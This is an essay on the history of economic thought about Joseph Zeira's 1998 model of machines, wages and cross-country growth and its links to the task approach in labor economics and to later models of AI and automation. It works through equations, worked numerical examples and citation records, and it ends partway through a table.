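# Joseph Zeira's 1998 paper "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth" and the history of the task approach in labor economics

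## What did Zeira's 1998 paper show?

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) is a paper by the economist Joseph Zeira about why some countries are so much richer than others. Zeira argues that new technologies often let firms replace workers with machines, but that buying the machines makes sense only where workers are expensive. Countries that already pay high wages therefore mechanize, which makes them richer still. Zeira developed this idea in a growth model in which output comes from many separate pieces of work, each of which a worker or a machine can do. Economists who write about artificial intelligence now often use models of this kind, which also resemble the task approach in labor economics. That research program studies jobs as bundles of tasks, and most accounts trace it to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane.

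Zeira is a macroeconomist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on technology and growth, income distribution, business cycles and the economy of Israel. He first released the paper in March 1995 through the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in November 1998. The two abstracts differ slightly. In the 1995 version, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, Zeira described machines that "perform the same job in the production process" as the workers they replace, and he traced large, lasting gaps between countries to "small differences in underlying parameters". In the 1998 abstract, he named productivity as the most important parameter.

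Neither abstract contains the words "task" or "automation". A task is a piece of the work needed to make a product, and either a worker or a machine can do it. Automation is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software. The 1998 paper uses the term "intermediate goods" where later authors write "tasks", and Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, treat the two as the same thing. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. Nakamura and Zeira wrote in a 2018 VoxEU column that it was around two-thirds for a long time but has fallen to about 60 percent of GDP in recent decades.

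Zeira wanted to explain why the gaps in output per person between countries are so large and persistent. In a later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006), he used figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, which show that output per person in 1500 was about 30 percent higher in Western Europe, its overseas offshoots and Japan than in the rest of the world. By 1820 it was about twice as high, and the gap kept widening after that. Differences in technology are an obvious possible explanation, but a machine invented in one country is usually for sale in others, so we would still need to explain why a poor country wouldn't simply buy it.

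### The model

The equations that follow come from Zeira's later restatements of the model, while the two main results are as he stated them in the 1998 abstract. The restatements differ from the original. For example, Zeira took the arrival of new machines as given in 1998 but let inventors respond to demand in 2006.

Start with a single final good, which people consume or invest. Firms make it from a great many intermediate goods, numbered along a line from 0 to 1. In the 2006 version they combine these goods according to a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form in which the final producer spends the same amount on every intermediate good, whatever the prices:

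ln Y = ln a + ∫₀¹ ln x(j) dj

Here Y is output, x(j) is the quantity of good j, and a is the country's overall productivity. The goods are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more useful.

Each intermediate good can be made by hand, which needs labor and perhaps some capital in the form of tools and buildings, or by machine, which needs less labor and more capital. In the simplest case, which Nakamura and Zeira use, making one unit of good j by hand takes one unit of labor and no capital, and making it by machine takes k(j) units of capital and no labor. Some machines cost far more than others, so it helps to order the goods from the cheapest machine to the most expensive. Zeira gives engineers and chief executives as examples of jobs at the expensive end.

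A firm then picks whichever technology is cheaper. It uses the machine for good j only if

R·k(j) ≤ w

where R is the gross cost of capital (interest plus depreciation) and w is the wage. This is the adoption condition, and almost everything else in the model follows from it.

Suppose a machine costs 10 a year in total and does the work of one person. A firm that buys it saves 2 a year in a country where the wage is 12, but loses 2 in a country where the wage is 8. Firms in the low-wage country therefore do better without the machine, and don't buy it even if they know all about it and can borrow on the same terms as anyone else.

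*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a historical example of the same arithmetic, drawn from the economic historian Robert Allen. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain but slowly in France and India. Allen argues that the machines saved less money in France and India because wages were lower there. Acemoglu also showed that the adoption condition does not depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. When he varied how easily the intermediate goods could substitute for one another, he still found a cutoff good, with machines used on one side and workers on the other. A higher wage relative to the cost of capital shifts the cutoff so that machines make more of the goods.

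The first of the two results in the 1998 abstract is that firms adopt these technologies only in countries with high productivity. In an economy with no machines, competition sets the wage equal to a. If even the cheapest machine costs more than that, no firm buys one. A country can therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely, even if the machines are sold in neighboring countries.

### How a small gap becomes a large one

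The second result is that adopting machines amplifies productivity differences between countries. A simplified version of the model shows how. Production is still Cobb-Douglas, one worker makes one unit of any good, and every country can get capital at the same given cost R. Machines do a share f of the tasks, the ones where they are cheapest.

Competition pushes the price of each good down to its cost, which is R·k(j) for a machine-made good and w for a handmade one. Since the final producer spends equally on all goods, x(j) equals Y divided by that price. Substituting this into the production function makes Y cancel, and what remains is the condition that firms earn zero profit:

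(1 − f)·ln w + ∫₀^f ln(R·k(j)) dj = ln a

An equation of the same form appears in Zeira's 2005 draft of *Machines as Engines of Growth*, where handwork also uses some capital.

The left side is the average cost of a task, in logarithms. If productivity rises by 1 percent, the average cost of a task must also rise by 1 percent, or firms would make profits that are impossible under competition. The cost of machines is fixed because R and k(j) are given, so the whole increase must come from wages. Wages are the cost of only a fraction 1 − f of the tasks, so the wage rises by 1/(1 − f) percent.

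If one country is 10 percent more productive than another and machines do the same share of tasks, f, in both, its wages are higher by more than 10 percent. The wage gap is about 15 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 21 percent when they do half.

A textbook growth model would also produce the results so far. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, a capital share of one-third and a given cost of capital, it turns the same 10 percent into the same 15 percent. Zeira's model differs in that f changes. The more productive country has higher wages, so more machines meet the adoption condition there.

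How much this adds depends on how fast machine costs rise from one task to the next. *Technology and Labor Regulations* (Alesina, Battisti and Zeira, 2017) makes the convenient assumption that k(j) = κ/(1 − j), where κ is a constant, so the cost rises without limit as j approaches 1. In the simplified version, this gives f = ln(a/Rκ) and w = Rκ/(1 − f). The labor share is 1 − f, so output per worker is w/(1 − f). A 10 percent productivity gap then has the following effects.

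| Share of tasks automated in the less productive country | Wage gap if f is the same in both | Wage gap if f adjusts | Gap in output per worker if f adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 15.4% | 16.7% | 36% |
| One-half | 21.0% | 23.6% | 53% |

The wage gap barely changes when f can vary, because the last task a firm automates is one where the machine costs as much as the worker, so automating it saves almost nothing. But the gap in output per worker more than doubles, from 15 to 36 percent in the first row, because the more productive country has much more capital per worker. The output gap is the relevant one here, since the puzzle was about output per person.

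These are illustrations, not estimates. If machine costs climbed more steeply, f would move less and the output gap would fall back toward 15 percent. Larger productivity gaps also give extreme results. With the same starting point of one-third, a second country that is 50 percent more productive has about six and a half times the output per worker, but a labor share of only 26 percent, far below any in the figures above.

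More expensive machines affect wages and output in much the same way as lower productivity. In the first row of the table, a 10 percent rise in the cost of machines would lower the wage by about 4 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent. In the 2006 paper, Zeira gave import costs as one reason machines might be expensive in a poor country, and he connected this with cross-country evidence that expensive investment goods go together with slow growth.

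The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that productivity differs between countries to begin with. Zeira attributed this to geography, infrastructure and "other factors", so the model explains how a gap grows but not how it starts. The second, explicit in the later versions, is that countries do not trade intermediate goods. If they did, a low-wage country could import the machine-made goods and concentrate on the handmade ones, and it would lose less by failing to mechanize.

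### Wages and machines push each other up

In Zeira's model, high wages lead firms to buy machines, and the machines in turn raise wages, even though they replace workers. Nakamura and Zeira's summary of the 1998 paper explains that demand for labor falls in the tasks that machines take over, but the remaining workers have more capital to work with, which raises their productivity and their wages.

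The zero-profit condition can be used to estimate the size of this effect. In the earlier example, a machine costs 10 and the wage is 12. If machines already do a third of all tasks, and someone invents machines that also cost 10 for a further 1 percent of tasks, firms adopt them and the wage rises by a little under 0.3 percent, to about 12.03. Firms then gain by buying a machine that costs 12.02, which was not worth buying when the wage was 12.

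In the 2006 paper, Zeira examined whether this process keeps going and concluded that it again depends on productivity. Above a certain threshold, each round of mechanization raises wages enough to pay for the next, and growth continues forever. Below it, mechanization slows down and stops, or never starts. The gap between two regions on either side of the threshold grows without limit, even if they began fairly close together. Zeira had already listed divergence and periods of rapid growth in the 1998 abstract among the things his model helps to explain. The simplified version also produces a growth spurt. In a country with no machines, a 1 percent rise in productivity raises output per worker by 1 percent. Once the country crosses the threshold and starts to mechanize, the same 1 percent raises output per worker by 2 percent, and by more as f increases.

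The feedback needs capital to be available at a steady price. When Acemoglu reworked the model with a fixed stock of capital, the effect on wages changed sign. In his version, slightly more automation lowers the amount an extra worker adds to output, because the same machines are spread over more tasks while the displaced workers crowd into fewer. Zeira's more optimistic conclusion is therefore most reliable for a country that can borrow abroad at the world interest rate, or over a period long enough for saving to build up the capital.

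### Does the evidence fit?

Some evidence from rich countries supports the adoption condition. Alesina and colleagues argued that laws against firing raise the wages of low-skilled workers relative to high-skilled ones. If Zeira's mechanism is right, countries with strict laws should mechanize low-skilled work more and high-skilled work less. They compared countries by employment protection, union membership and collective bargaining coverage, and their data on capital, productivity and patents broadly fit the prediction. This is evidence that wages influence the choice of technology, but it is less informative about the much larger gap between rich and poor countries.

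Comin and Mestieri (2017), *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, is more relevant to that gap. It studies how technologies spread across countries over two centuries. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delay before a new technology reaches poor countries has shrunk toward the delay in rich ones, but poor countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use a technology once they have it. They attribute a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes to the delays, and the twentieth-century divergence to intensity of use.

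This is hard to reconcile with Zeira's first result if the result means that the machines never arrive, but much easier if each use of a machine counts as a separate task. A tractor may pay for itself on a few large farms in a poor country and nowhere else, so the country will have only a few tractors. That reading keeps the adoption condition intact, but it requires more variation in costs than the simple model has, where every firm making a given good faces the same wage and makes the same choice.

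## Did the labor economists' task approach come from Zeira?

The labor economists who founded the task approach in 2003 probably did not get it from Zeira. Nothing suggests that they did, and Zeira credited two earlier authors with the idea of machines taking over jobs. The labor economists wanted to know why computers benefited college graduates more than other workers. Their model shares some arithmetic with Zeira's but has a very different background.

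### Two precursors from the early 1960s

In the 2005 draft of *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira traced the idea of innovations that replace labor with capital to H. J. Habakkuk and David Champernowne. Habakkuk, an economic historian, argued in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) that American manufacturers adopted labor-saving machinery faster than British ones because labor was scarcer and more expensive in America. His argument is close to Zeira's adoption condition, stated in prose and applied to two countries.

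Champernowne was an economist at Nuffield College, Oxford. Zeira dated his work to 1963, probably meaning *A Dynamic Growth Model Involving A Production Function*, a chapter that first appeared in 1961. In it, Champernowne started from what he called a "convenient simplification" that, with a given state of technical knowledge and a given supply of land, total output depends only on how much labor and capital are in use. Economists call this relationship the aggregate production function. In such a function, capital can usually substitute for labor a little at a time, which is odd because many actual jobs don't allow that.

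A task model avoids the problem. Suppose an economy has a hundred jobs, and each needs either one worker or one machine. As the economy acquires more machines, it mechanizes the jobs one by one, starting with the cheapest to mechanize. Capital then replaces labor gradually across the economy, even though each job switches all at once. Nakamura and Zeira call Champernowne's model the first task-based model and say it gave the aggregate production function a foundation in individual production decisions.

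They credit the 1998 paper with putting a model of this kind into a framework of economic growth and general equilibrium, where wages and prices adjust until all markets clear. Zeira is describing his own contribution here, and Champernowne had already called his chapter a growth model. Roughly speaking, Zeira used a model like Champernowne's to answer a question like Habakkuk's. His results about countries are more clearly new. They show that only productive countries mechanize and that mechanization widens the gaps between countries.

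*Tasks, Technology, and Factor Prices in the Neoclassical Production Sector* (2018) also groups Champernowne with Zeira, as authors who used tasks to study growth and the substitution of capital for labor. It separately lists research on the jobs and earnings of different skill groups, and the labor economists' task approach belongs with that research.

### The 2003 model

By the late 1990s, labor economists had repeatedly found that industries and firms with more computers also employed more college graduates. Many called this skill-biased technical change, meaning technical change that raises demand for skilled workers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that this "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause", and asked what computers do at work.

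They answered that computers follow explicit rules. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following programmed instructions, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Routine tasks included monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and keeping records. Nonroutine tasks included medical diagnosis, legal writing and driving a truck. For the idea of nonroutine tasks, they drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

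The model has one equation for output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor and C is computer capital. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. Because the equation adds L_R and C, computer capital is a perfect substitute for routine labor. Computers cannot replace nonroutine labor, but nonroutine workers become more productive when more routine work gets done. A lawyer, for example, writes a better brief after a more thorough search of past cases.

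The price of a unit of computer capital, ρ, falls over time for reasons outside the model. Firms won't pay a worker more than ρ for work that a computer does at that price, so the routine wage w_R equals ρ. The nonroutine wage w_N then follows from the condition that firms earn zero profit:

β·ln w_N + (1 − β)·ln ρ = constant

If computers become 1 percent cheaper, the routine wage falls by 1 percent and the nonroutine wage rises by (1 − β)/β percent. When β is one-half, the rise is also 1 percent.

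Autor and colleagues took from a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy the idea that workers differ in how good they are at each kind of work and choose the kind that pays them more. Suppose β is one-half, and a worker could earn $10 an hour in a routine job or $9.60 in a nonroutine one. If computers become 10 percent cheaper, the routine job pays $9 and the nonroutine job about $10.70, so the worker switches. A worker who could earn only $5 in a nonroutine job stays in the routine one and takes the pay cut. College graduates are more likely to be good at nonroutine work, so cheaper computers raise the demand for them relative to other workers.

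### The evidence on computers and tasks

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work, which ordinary employment surveys don't record. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations after observing workplaces. They combined the ratings with census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998.

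The routine share of an industry's tasks in 1960 helped predict how far it later computerized. Industries whose routine shares differed by 10 percentage points in 1960 differed by an estimated 13 points or so in the share of workers using a computer in 1997. This is a sizable difference, but the routine share explained only about 10 percent of the variation between industries.

From 1970 to 1998, employment moved away from occupations heavy in routine tasks and toward those heavy in nonroutine analysis and communication. The shifts were largest in industries that computerized quickly. There was no significant relationship of this kind in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, which makes it less likely that the result reflects an older trend. But the result depends somewhat on how one measures tasks. With broader measures, one of the relationships was already significant in the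 1960s.

The work people did also changed while their job titles stayed the same. In 1976, a Department of Labor handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. According to the 2000 edition, many of them trained new staff and did research on the internet.

Autor and colleagues report in the paper's abstract that their model can explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. They calculated figures of this kind by estimating how many graduates employers typically hire for a given mix of tasks, then applying the changes in tasks to that estimate.

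The share that computers explain depends on which changes one counts. Shifts between occupations that the authors linked to computers account for only 20 to 25 percent over the full period. The share rises to 60 to 90 percent for 1980 to 1998, when they could also include changes within occupations. They called the exercise illustrative, partly because it treats computers as the cause of changes in tasks, whereas firms may decide on both together.

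### How similar are the two models?

| | Zeira | Autor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why are some countries so much richer than others? | Why did computers raise demand for college graduates? |
| Which tasks machines take over | Those where a machine costs no more than the labor it replaces | Those that follow explicit rules |
| What drives automation | New machines, together with wages high enough to justify buying them | The falling price of computers |
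| Workers | Identical, at least in the later versions | Differ in their ability at routine and nonroutine work |
| Data | The argument is theoretical | US occupations, industries and computer use, 1960–1998 |

The two models share more than the table shows. The zero-profit condition above has the same form as the one in Zeira's model, with β in place of the share of tasks that workers still do. In both models, cheaper machines raise the wage for that remaining work. A version of the adoption condition also appears in a footnote to the 2003 paper, where Autor and colleagues suggest that routine workers probably cost less than computers before the computer era.

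But β is fixed, while in Zeira's model the share of tasks done by workers falls as firms mechanize. If wages rise far enough in his model, firms will automate any task for which someone has invented a machine, but in the 2003 model no wage is high enough to make a firm automate a nonroutine task. The labor share in the 2003 model therefore can't fall below β. In the 1998 model it goes to zero in the long run, which Nakamura and Zeira count as a shortcoming.

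The models also differ on who gains. Zeira's workers all earn the same wage, so they all benefit when mechanization raises it. His model can explain an income gap between two countries, but not one between a bookkeeper and a manager in the same city. The model by Autor and colleagues has two wages that move in opposite directions, which they needed in order to explain rising demand for graduates.

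Their distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks was also easier to test. A researcher can judge whether a task follows explicit rules before anyone automates it, but the cost of a machine that does not yet exist is much harder to know. However, the distinction depended on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization and noting that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, were under development.

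### Did the labor economists know Zeira's paper?

The June 2003 accepted manuscript of the 2003 paper has a long reference list that does not include Zeira. The bibliographic database IDEAS also omits him from the references for another edition of *The skill content of recent technological change*, issued by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, but it lists only the works it could match. An author can still add a reference at the proof stage, but neither list gives any sign that Zeira's paper was a source.

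Autor and his coauthors could easily have come across Zeira's article. It was one of ten in the November 1998 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and their 2003 paper cites four of the other nine. One, by Acemoglu, comes directly before Zeira's. Another, on computers and inequality, is by Autor himself, with Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger. The other two are by Stephen Machin and John Van Reenen, and by Eli Berman, John Bound and Machin. Katz had been an editor of the journal since 1991, according to LittleSis, a database of influential people, and Autor and his colleagues thank both him and Acemoglu for suggestions. It would be surprising if none of the three coauthors had at least seen the title of Zeira's paper.

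However, a labor economist who saw the title of Zeira's paper did not necessarily use its model. The title refers to economic growth, the abstract does not mention tasks, and the paper's subject is differences between countries. A labor economist looking for work on computers and skills could easily have passed over it.

In one footnote, Autor and colleagues compare their model with a "related model" of computers and wages by Lex Borghans and Bas ter Weel, and elsewhere they cite historians on machines replacing repetitive labor during the Industrial Revolution. Zeira's paper would have fitted in either place, so its absence suggests that they either did not know his model or did not connect it with theirs.

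The labor economists named a different predecessor, Herbert Simon. His 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" was the earliest treatment of their question that they knew, and they wrote that it introduced many of the ideas in their paper. Simon observed, for example, that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine that can't search for a part can still pick it up if the part always arrives in the same place.

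The authors most likely developed their approach independently of Zeira, because the paper has other sources for its main ideas: Simon for the division of work between people and computers, Polanyi for its limits, and Roy for how workers choose their jobs. The missing citation doesn't prove that they had never read Zeira, and only their own testimony or early drafts could settle that.

Two decades later, Autor still did not count Zeira among the founders. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, gives a list of works on which the task model builds. It begins with a 1977 trade model by Rudiger Dornbusch, Stanley Fischer and Paul Samuelson, and it includes the 2003 paper but not Zeira's. Yet the production function in the slides is much closer to Zeira's than to the one from 2003:

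ln Y = ∫ ln y(x) dx

Here y(x) is the amount of task x, and the tasks lie along a line of length 1, as in Zeira's 2006 paper. The main difference is that the range of tasks can shift, so that new tasks replace old ones.

The resemblance probably came through Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose joint papers are on Autor's list. In his literature review *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) names Zeira's 1998 paper among the works that his own later model with Acemoglu builds on. In the same footnote, he credits Autor and colleagues with the idea of modeling the substitution of capital for labor at the level of tasks. Zeira had published such a model five years before they did, so Restrepo is mistaken about who did it first, but his account is more accurate about where labor economists found the idea.

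## Who cited the paper before 2017, and for what?

Before 2017, about four works a year cited Zeira's paper, most of them on economic growth, wages, or the division of income between workers and owners of capital. Only about a third of the works that cited it up to 2009 are about growth or income gaps between countries, so the common description of it as known mainly in development economics, the study of poor countries, is only partly right. Citations rose sharply after 2017, but the common description of this as a rediscovery is also only partly right, because researchers writing about robots and automation had begun to cite the paper a few years earlier.

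### How often economists cited it

The citation counts below come from RePEc, a database of economics papers that supplies the websites IDEAS and EconPapers. EconPapers listed 260 citations of Zeira's article in March 2025 and 3,440 of the 2003 article by Autor and colleagues in April 2026. The year between the two counts explains little of the thirteenfold difference.

RePEc listed 3,883 citations to all of Zeira's work in June 2026, and the 1998 paper accounts for only about 7 percent of them. Many of the recent citations come from papers on inequality and access to credit, the subject of a well-known 1993 article he wrote with Oded Galor.

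IDEAS also lists the works that cite Zeira's 1998 paper. A copy of the list from December 2025 has 225 entries. In the table, the date for each work is that of its earliest version.

| Years | Works citing Zeira | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 42 | 3 |
| 2010–2013 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 2014–2015 | 22 | 11 |
| 2016–2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018–2019 | 30 | 15 |
| 2020–2025 | 107 | 18 |

Citations first jumped in 2014, fell back for two years, and then rose well above their earlier peak. Part of the later rise must have come from more economists writing about robots and AI by then, and the list doesn't show how much came from new interest in Zeira.

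The list has gaps and a few duplicates. It omits even the 2017 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which uses Zeira's model. It also groups all versions of a paper together without showing which ones cite Zeira, and some authors may have added the citation in a later draft. But 14 of the 22 works from 2014 and 2015 have no version later than 2016, so citations probably did jump in those years.

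### Who the early readers were

Judging by their titles, the 42 works up to 2009 fall into three groups of similar size. One group is about growth and the gaps between countries, as Zeira's abstract would suggest. It includes a 2001 article by Diego Restuccia and Carlos Urrutia on the price of investment goods and a 2008 article by Jacques Sadik on technology adoption and divergence. In economic history, Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta cited Zeira in a 2009 article on why the cotton industry moved from India to Lancashire, in which they stressed wages and other costs.

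Another group is about labor-saving innovation and the labor share. It includes the earliest work on the list, *The Medium Run* (1997) by the macroeconomist Olivier Blanchard, which deals with unemployment and income shares in rich countries. It came out before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published Zeira's article, so Blanchard must have cited the 1995 version.

The remaining works are mostly about wages, inequality and employment. Paul Beaudry and David Green cited Zeira in a 2000 paper on wages in the United States and Germany, and in a 2005 *Journal of Labor Economics* article on American wages. Some economists who studied wages therefore knew Zeira's paper before Autor, Levy and Murnane published theirs.

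However, Beaudry, Zeira himself and the Colombian economist Hernando Zuleta, with their coauthors, wrote 17 of the 42 works that cited the paper. With so many of its citations coming from three people, the paper was not yet a standard reference in any field, including development economics.

### A missing citation

Even economists working on Zeira's own question did not always cite him. Acemoglu and Zilibotti's *Productivity Differences* (2001) tries to explain income gaps between countries that all have access to the same machines, but its reference list does not include Zeira.

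Their explanation is that firms in rich countries design machines for skilled workers, who are scarce in poor countries. They give the example of Cummins, an American company that arranged in the early 1960s to produce the same truck engine with partners in Japan and India. The Japanese plant soon matched American costs. Costs at the Indian plant were 3.5 to 4.1 times as high, apparently because its workers lacked the technical skill to adapt the designs.

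The mathematics is close to Zeira's. Output again comes from goods on a line from 0 to 1, combined in the same Cobb-Douglas form, and there is again a cutoff. But the cutoff separates two kinds of workers, each with their own machines. Unskilled workers make the goods below a point J, and skilled workers make the rest:

J = 1 / (1 + √(n·h))

Here h is the ratio of skilled to unskilled labor supply, adjusted for productivity, and n is the ratio of machine types designed for skilled workers to those designed for unskilled workers. Inventors sell only in rich countries, so in the long run n equals the value of h there. If h is 1 in the rich country and one-quarter in the poor one, then n is 1, and J is one-half in the rich country but two-thirds in the poor one. For a sixth of all goods, the poor country uses unskilled workers where the rich country uses skilled ones, and those workers are less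 productive because inventors have focused on machines for skilled workers.

With data on schooling and capital, Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model predicted that output per worker in poor countries would average 28 percent of the American level. A standard growth model predicted 41 percent, and the actual figure was 21 percent. Their explanation was therefore a serious rival to Zeira's, and their paper, *Productivity Differences*, became more cited than his, with 465 citations listed on EconPapers in May 2026.

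At least one of them had probably come across Zeira's paper. They cite the two articles printed directly before it in the same journal issue, and they thank seminar participants at his university. Perhaps they saw no close connection because firms in their model buy machines for reasons other than high wages.

### Acemoglu on scarce labor

By the end of the decade, Acemoglu was using Zeira's model in detail to study a question that has little to do with poor countries. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* examines Habakkuk's claim that expensive labor encourages new technology. There is also a reason to expect the opposite, since a technology that makes each worker more productive is worth less to a firm with few workers to use it.

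Acemoglu's answer depends on the marginal product of labor, the output that one more worker adds. He called a technology strongly labor saving if it lowers this amount, and he showed that scarce labor encourages only technologies of that kind. In most standard growth models, including any with Cobb-Douglas production and fixed exponents, new technology raises the marginal product of labor, so Habakkuk's claim fails.

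Acemoglu needed a plausible model in which the claim could hold, and he found one in Zeira's. In his basic extension of that model, whether the claim holds depends on the labor share and on how quickly the cost of new technology rises. It always holds in a variation with an additional factor of production, such as land.

A numerical example in Acemoglu's paper shows how automation can add to the job losses from a minimum wage. The level of technology ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher level shifts more tasks from workers to capital. At the market wage of 4, the level is 0.75. When the government sets a minimum wage of 5, the level rises to 0.80 and employment falls by 49 percent. Acemoglu's equations imply that employment would have fallen by only 28 percent if the technology had stayed at 0.75. The additional job losses come from automation that the higher wage made profitable.

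Acemoglu also changed the vocabulary from intermediate goods to tasks. He grouped Zeira's work with Champernowne's as models of "machines replacing tasks previously performed by labor", which makes the similarity to the labor economists' approach much easier to see. He also noted a related 2001 growth model by Martin Hellwig and Andreas Irmen.

### Two footnotes from 2011

Acemoglu soon had a chance to connect the two literatures in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, a chapter of more than a hundred pages that he and Autor published in the *Handbook of Labor Economics* in 2011. They released a draft in 2010, the year Acemoglu's article on scarce labor appeared in print, so he knew Zeira's model at the time.

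Acemoglu and Autor cite Zeira in footnote 65 of their chapter, where they list his model with Champernowne's among related models of growth. They do not mention him in footnote 62, where they trace the task approach to assignment models.

An assignment model explains which workers do which jobs, and what they earn. Suppose a senior accountant can complete 6 audits or 12 tax returns in a week, while a junior can complete 1 audit or 6 tax returns. The senior is faster at both, but in the time each takes to do one audit, the senior could complete 2 tax returns and the junior could complete 6, so it makes sense for the senior to do the audits. Economists such as Jan Tinbergen and Michael Sattinger had extended this reasoning to whole labor markets by the 1970s to explain why earnings are so unequal, without needing to include machines in their models.

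In the chapter's model, tasks range from simple to complex. Low-skilled workers do the simplest tasks, middle-skilled workers do those in between, and high-skilled workers do the most complex. Machines can compete with all three groups. If they take over tasks in the middle, the wages of middle-skilled workers fall relative to everyone else's, the pattern Acemoglu and Autor wanted to explain.

The chapter's model becomes an assignment model if the machines are removed, and essentially Zeira's model if the machines stay but all the workers are identical, since it also combines tasks in the Cobb-Douglas form. The two footnotes make sense in a chapter about pay differences between skill groups, which Zeira's 1998 model does not address, but they are less fair as a history of the idea that machines compete with workers for tasks. A labor economist who learned the subject from the chapter would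 have had little reason to look Zeira up.

### Automation before 2017

Of the 22 citing works from 2014 and 2015, four have robots or machines in their titles. Two have almost the same title, *Rise of the Machines* by Andy Feng and Georg Graetz and *The Rise of the Machines* by David Hémous and Morten Olsen. The others are *Robots at Work*, by Graetz and Guy Michaels, and *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues.

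Hémous and Olsen applied Zeira's idea that high wages encourage automation to inequality, with the wages of low-skilled workers as the trigger. Laurence Kotlikoff and Jeffrey Sachs, two of the four economists who wrote *Robots Are Us*, had argued in 2012 that automation can do lasting damage by reducing what current workers earn, so that they save less and the economy accumulates less capital. This is nearly the reverse of the feedback between wages and machines in Zeira's model.

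The clearest credit to Zeira from this period is in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2016 working paper, *The Race Between Machine and Man*. In their June 2017 revision, they called his article the "first important recent contribution" to task-based models, after A. D. Roy's much older work. They listed it ahead of *Productivity Differences* and the 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, and described his model as a special case of their own. Six years earlier, Acemoglu had cited Zeira in a footnote on related growth models.

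Acemoglu and Restrepo's original abstract already describes a "task-based framework" for studying automation. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2016) reproduced it in *機械と人間との競争* on May 25, 2016. Even if Acemoglu and Restrepo added the sentence about Zeira only in the revision, they did so some months before Aghion and his coauthors released their paper on AI. So 2017 is a reasonable date for when Zeira's model started to become widely known, but too late for its rediscovery.

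It is easy to see why Acemoglu and Restrepo called Zeira's model a special case. They also place tasks along a line, and a firm automates task i only if a machine exists for it and

R·γ(i) ≤ w

where γ(i) is how much a worker produces in that task compared with a unit of capital. This is Zeira's adoption condition with γ(i) in place of k(j).

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main addition is new tasks, which only people can do at first. In 2000, for example, about 70 percent of American software developers had job titles that were new. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that faster growth in occupations with new titles accounted for about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007.

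New tasks can help the labor share recover. In the model, a burst of automation makes labor cheaper relative to what it produces, so inventors profit less from further automation and more from creating new work for people. Under some conditions, the two kinds of innovation advance at the same rate and the labor share stabilizes. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task and the labor share falls to zero, as it does in Zeira's model.

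## How did it become a standard model in the economics of AI?

Economists who study AI took up Zeira's model largely through a short 2017 restatement. The restatement is simple, and it treats AI as one more round of a process that began with the Industrial Revolution. Its obvious flaw is that it predicts the labor share will keep falling as firms automate. Much of the later work on AI and growth modifies the model to avoid that prediction, although one recent paper accepts it.

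### The 2017 restatement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones describe AI as the latest form of automation, after the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and computer chips. They say they build on Zeira's paper and the 2016 draft by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Their first model appears under the heading "The Zeira (1998) Model of Automation and Growth", and they call it "clear and elegant".

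Their version has n tasks in a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i, A is overall productivity, and the exponents add up to 1. One unit of labor does one unit of any task that firms have not automated. Once they automate a task, one unit of capital can replace each unit of labor.

Suppose for simplicity that all tasks are equally important and lie along a line of length 1, as in Zeira's version. Let α be the share that firms have automated, which was f in the earlier equations. The economy's capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks and its labor L over the others, so each automated task gets K/α and each of the others gets L/(1 − α). Output is then

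Y = A · (K/α)^α · (L/(1 − α))^(1−α)

As long as α stays the same, the α and 1 − α in the denominators only multiply output by a constant. Aghion and colleagues leave that constant out and write

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

This is the production function in most economics textbooks, where α is a number that matches capital's share of income. In the restatement, α is also the share of tasks that machines do, so automation can change it.

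To find the growth rate, suppose that A grows at a rate g and that people invest a constant fraction of their income. In the long run, capital per person grows as fast as output per person. Output per person therefore grows by g directly, plus α times its own growth rate because of the added capital. Solving for that growth rate gives

growth of output per person = g / (1 − α)

With g at 1 percent a year, the formula gives the following results.

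| Share of tasks automated (α) | Labor share | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 67% | 1.5% |
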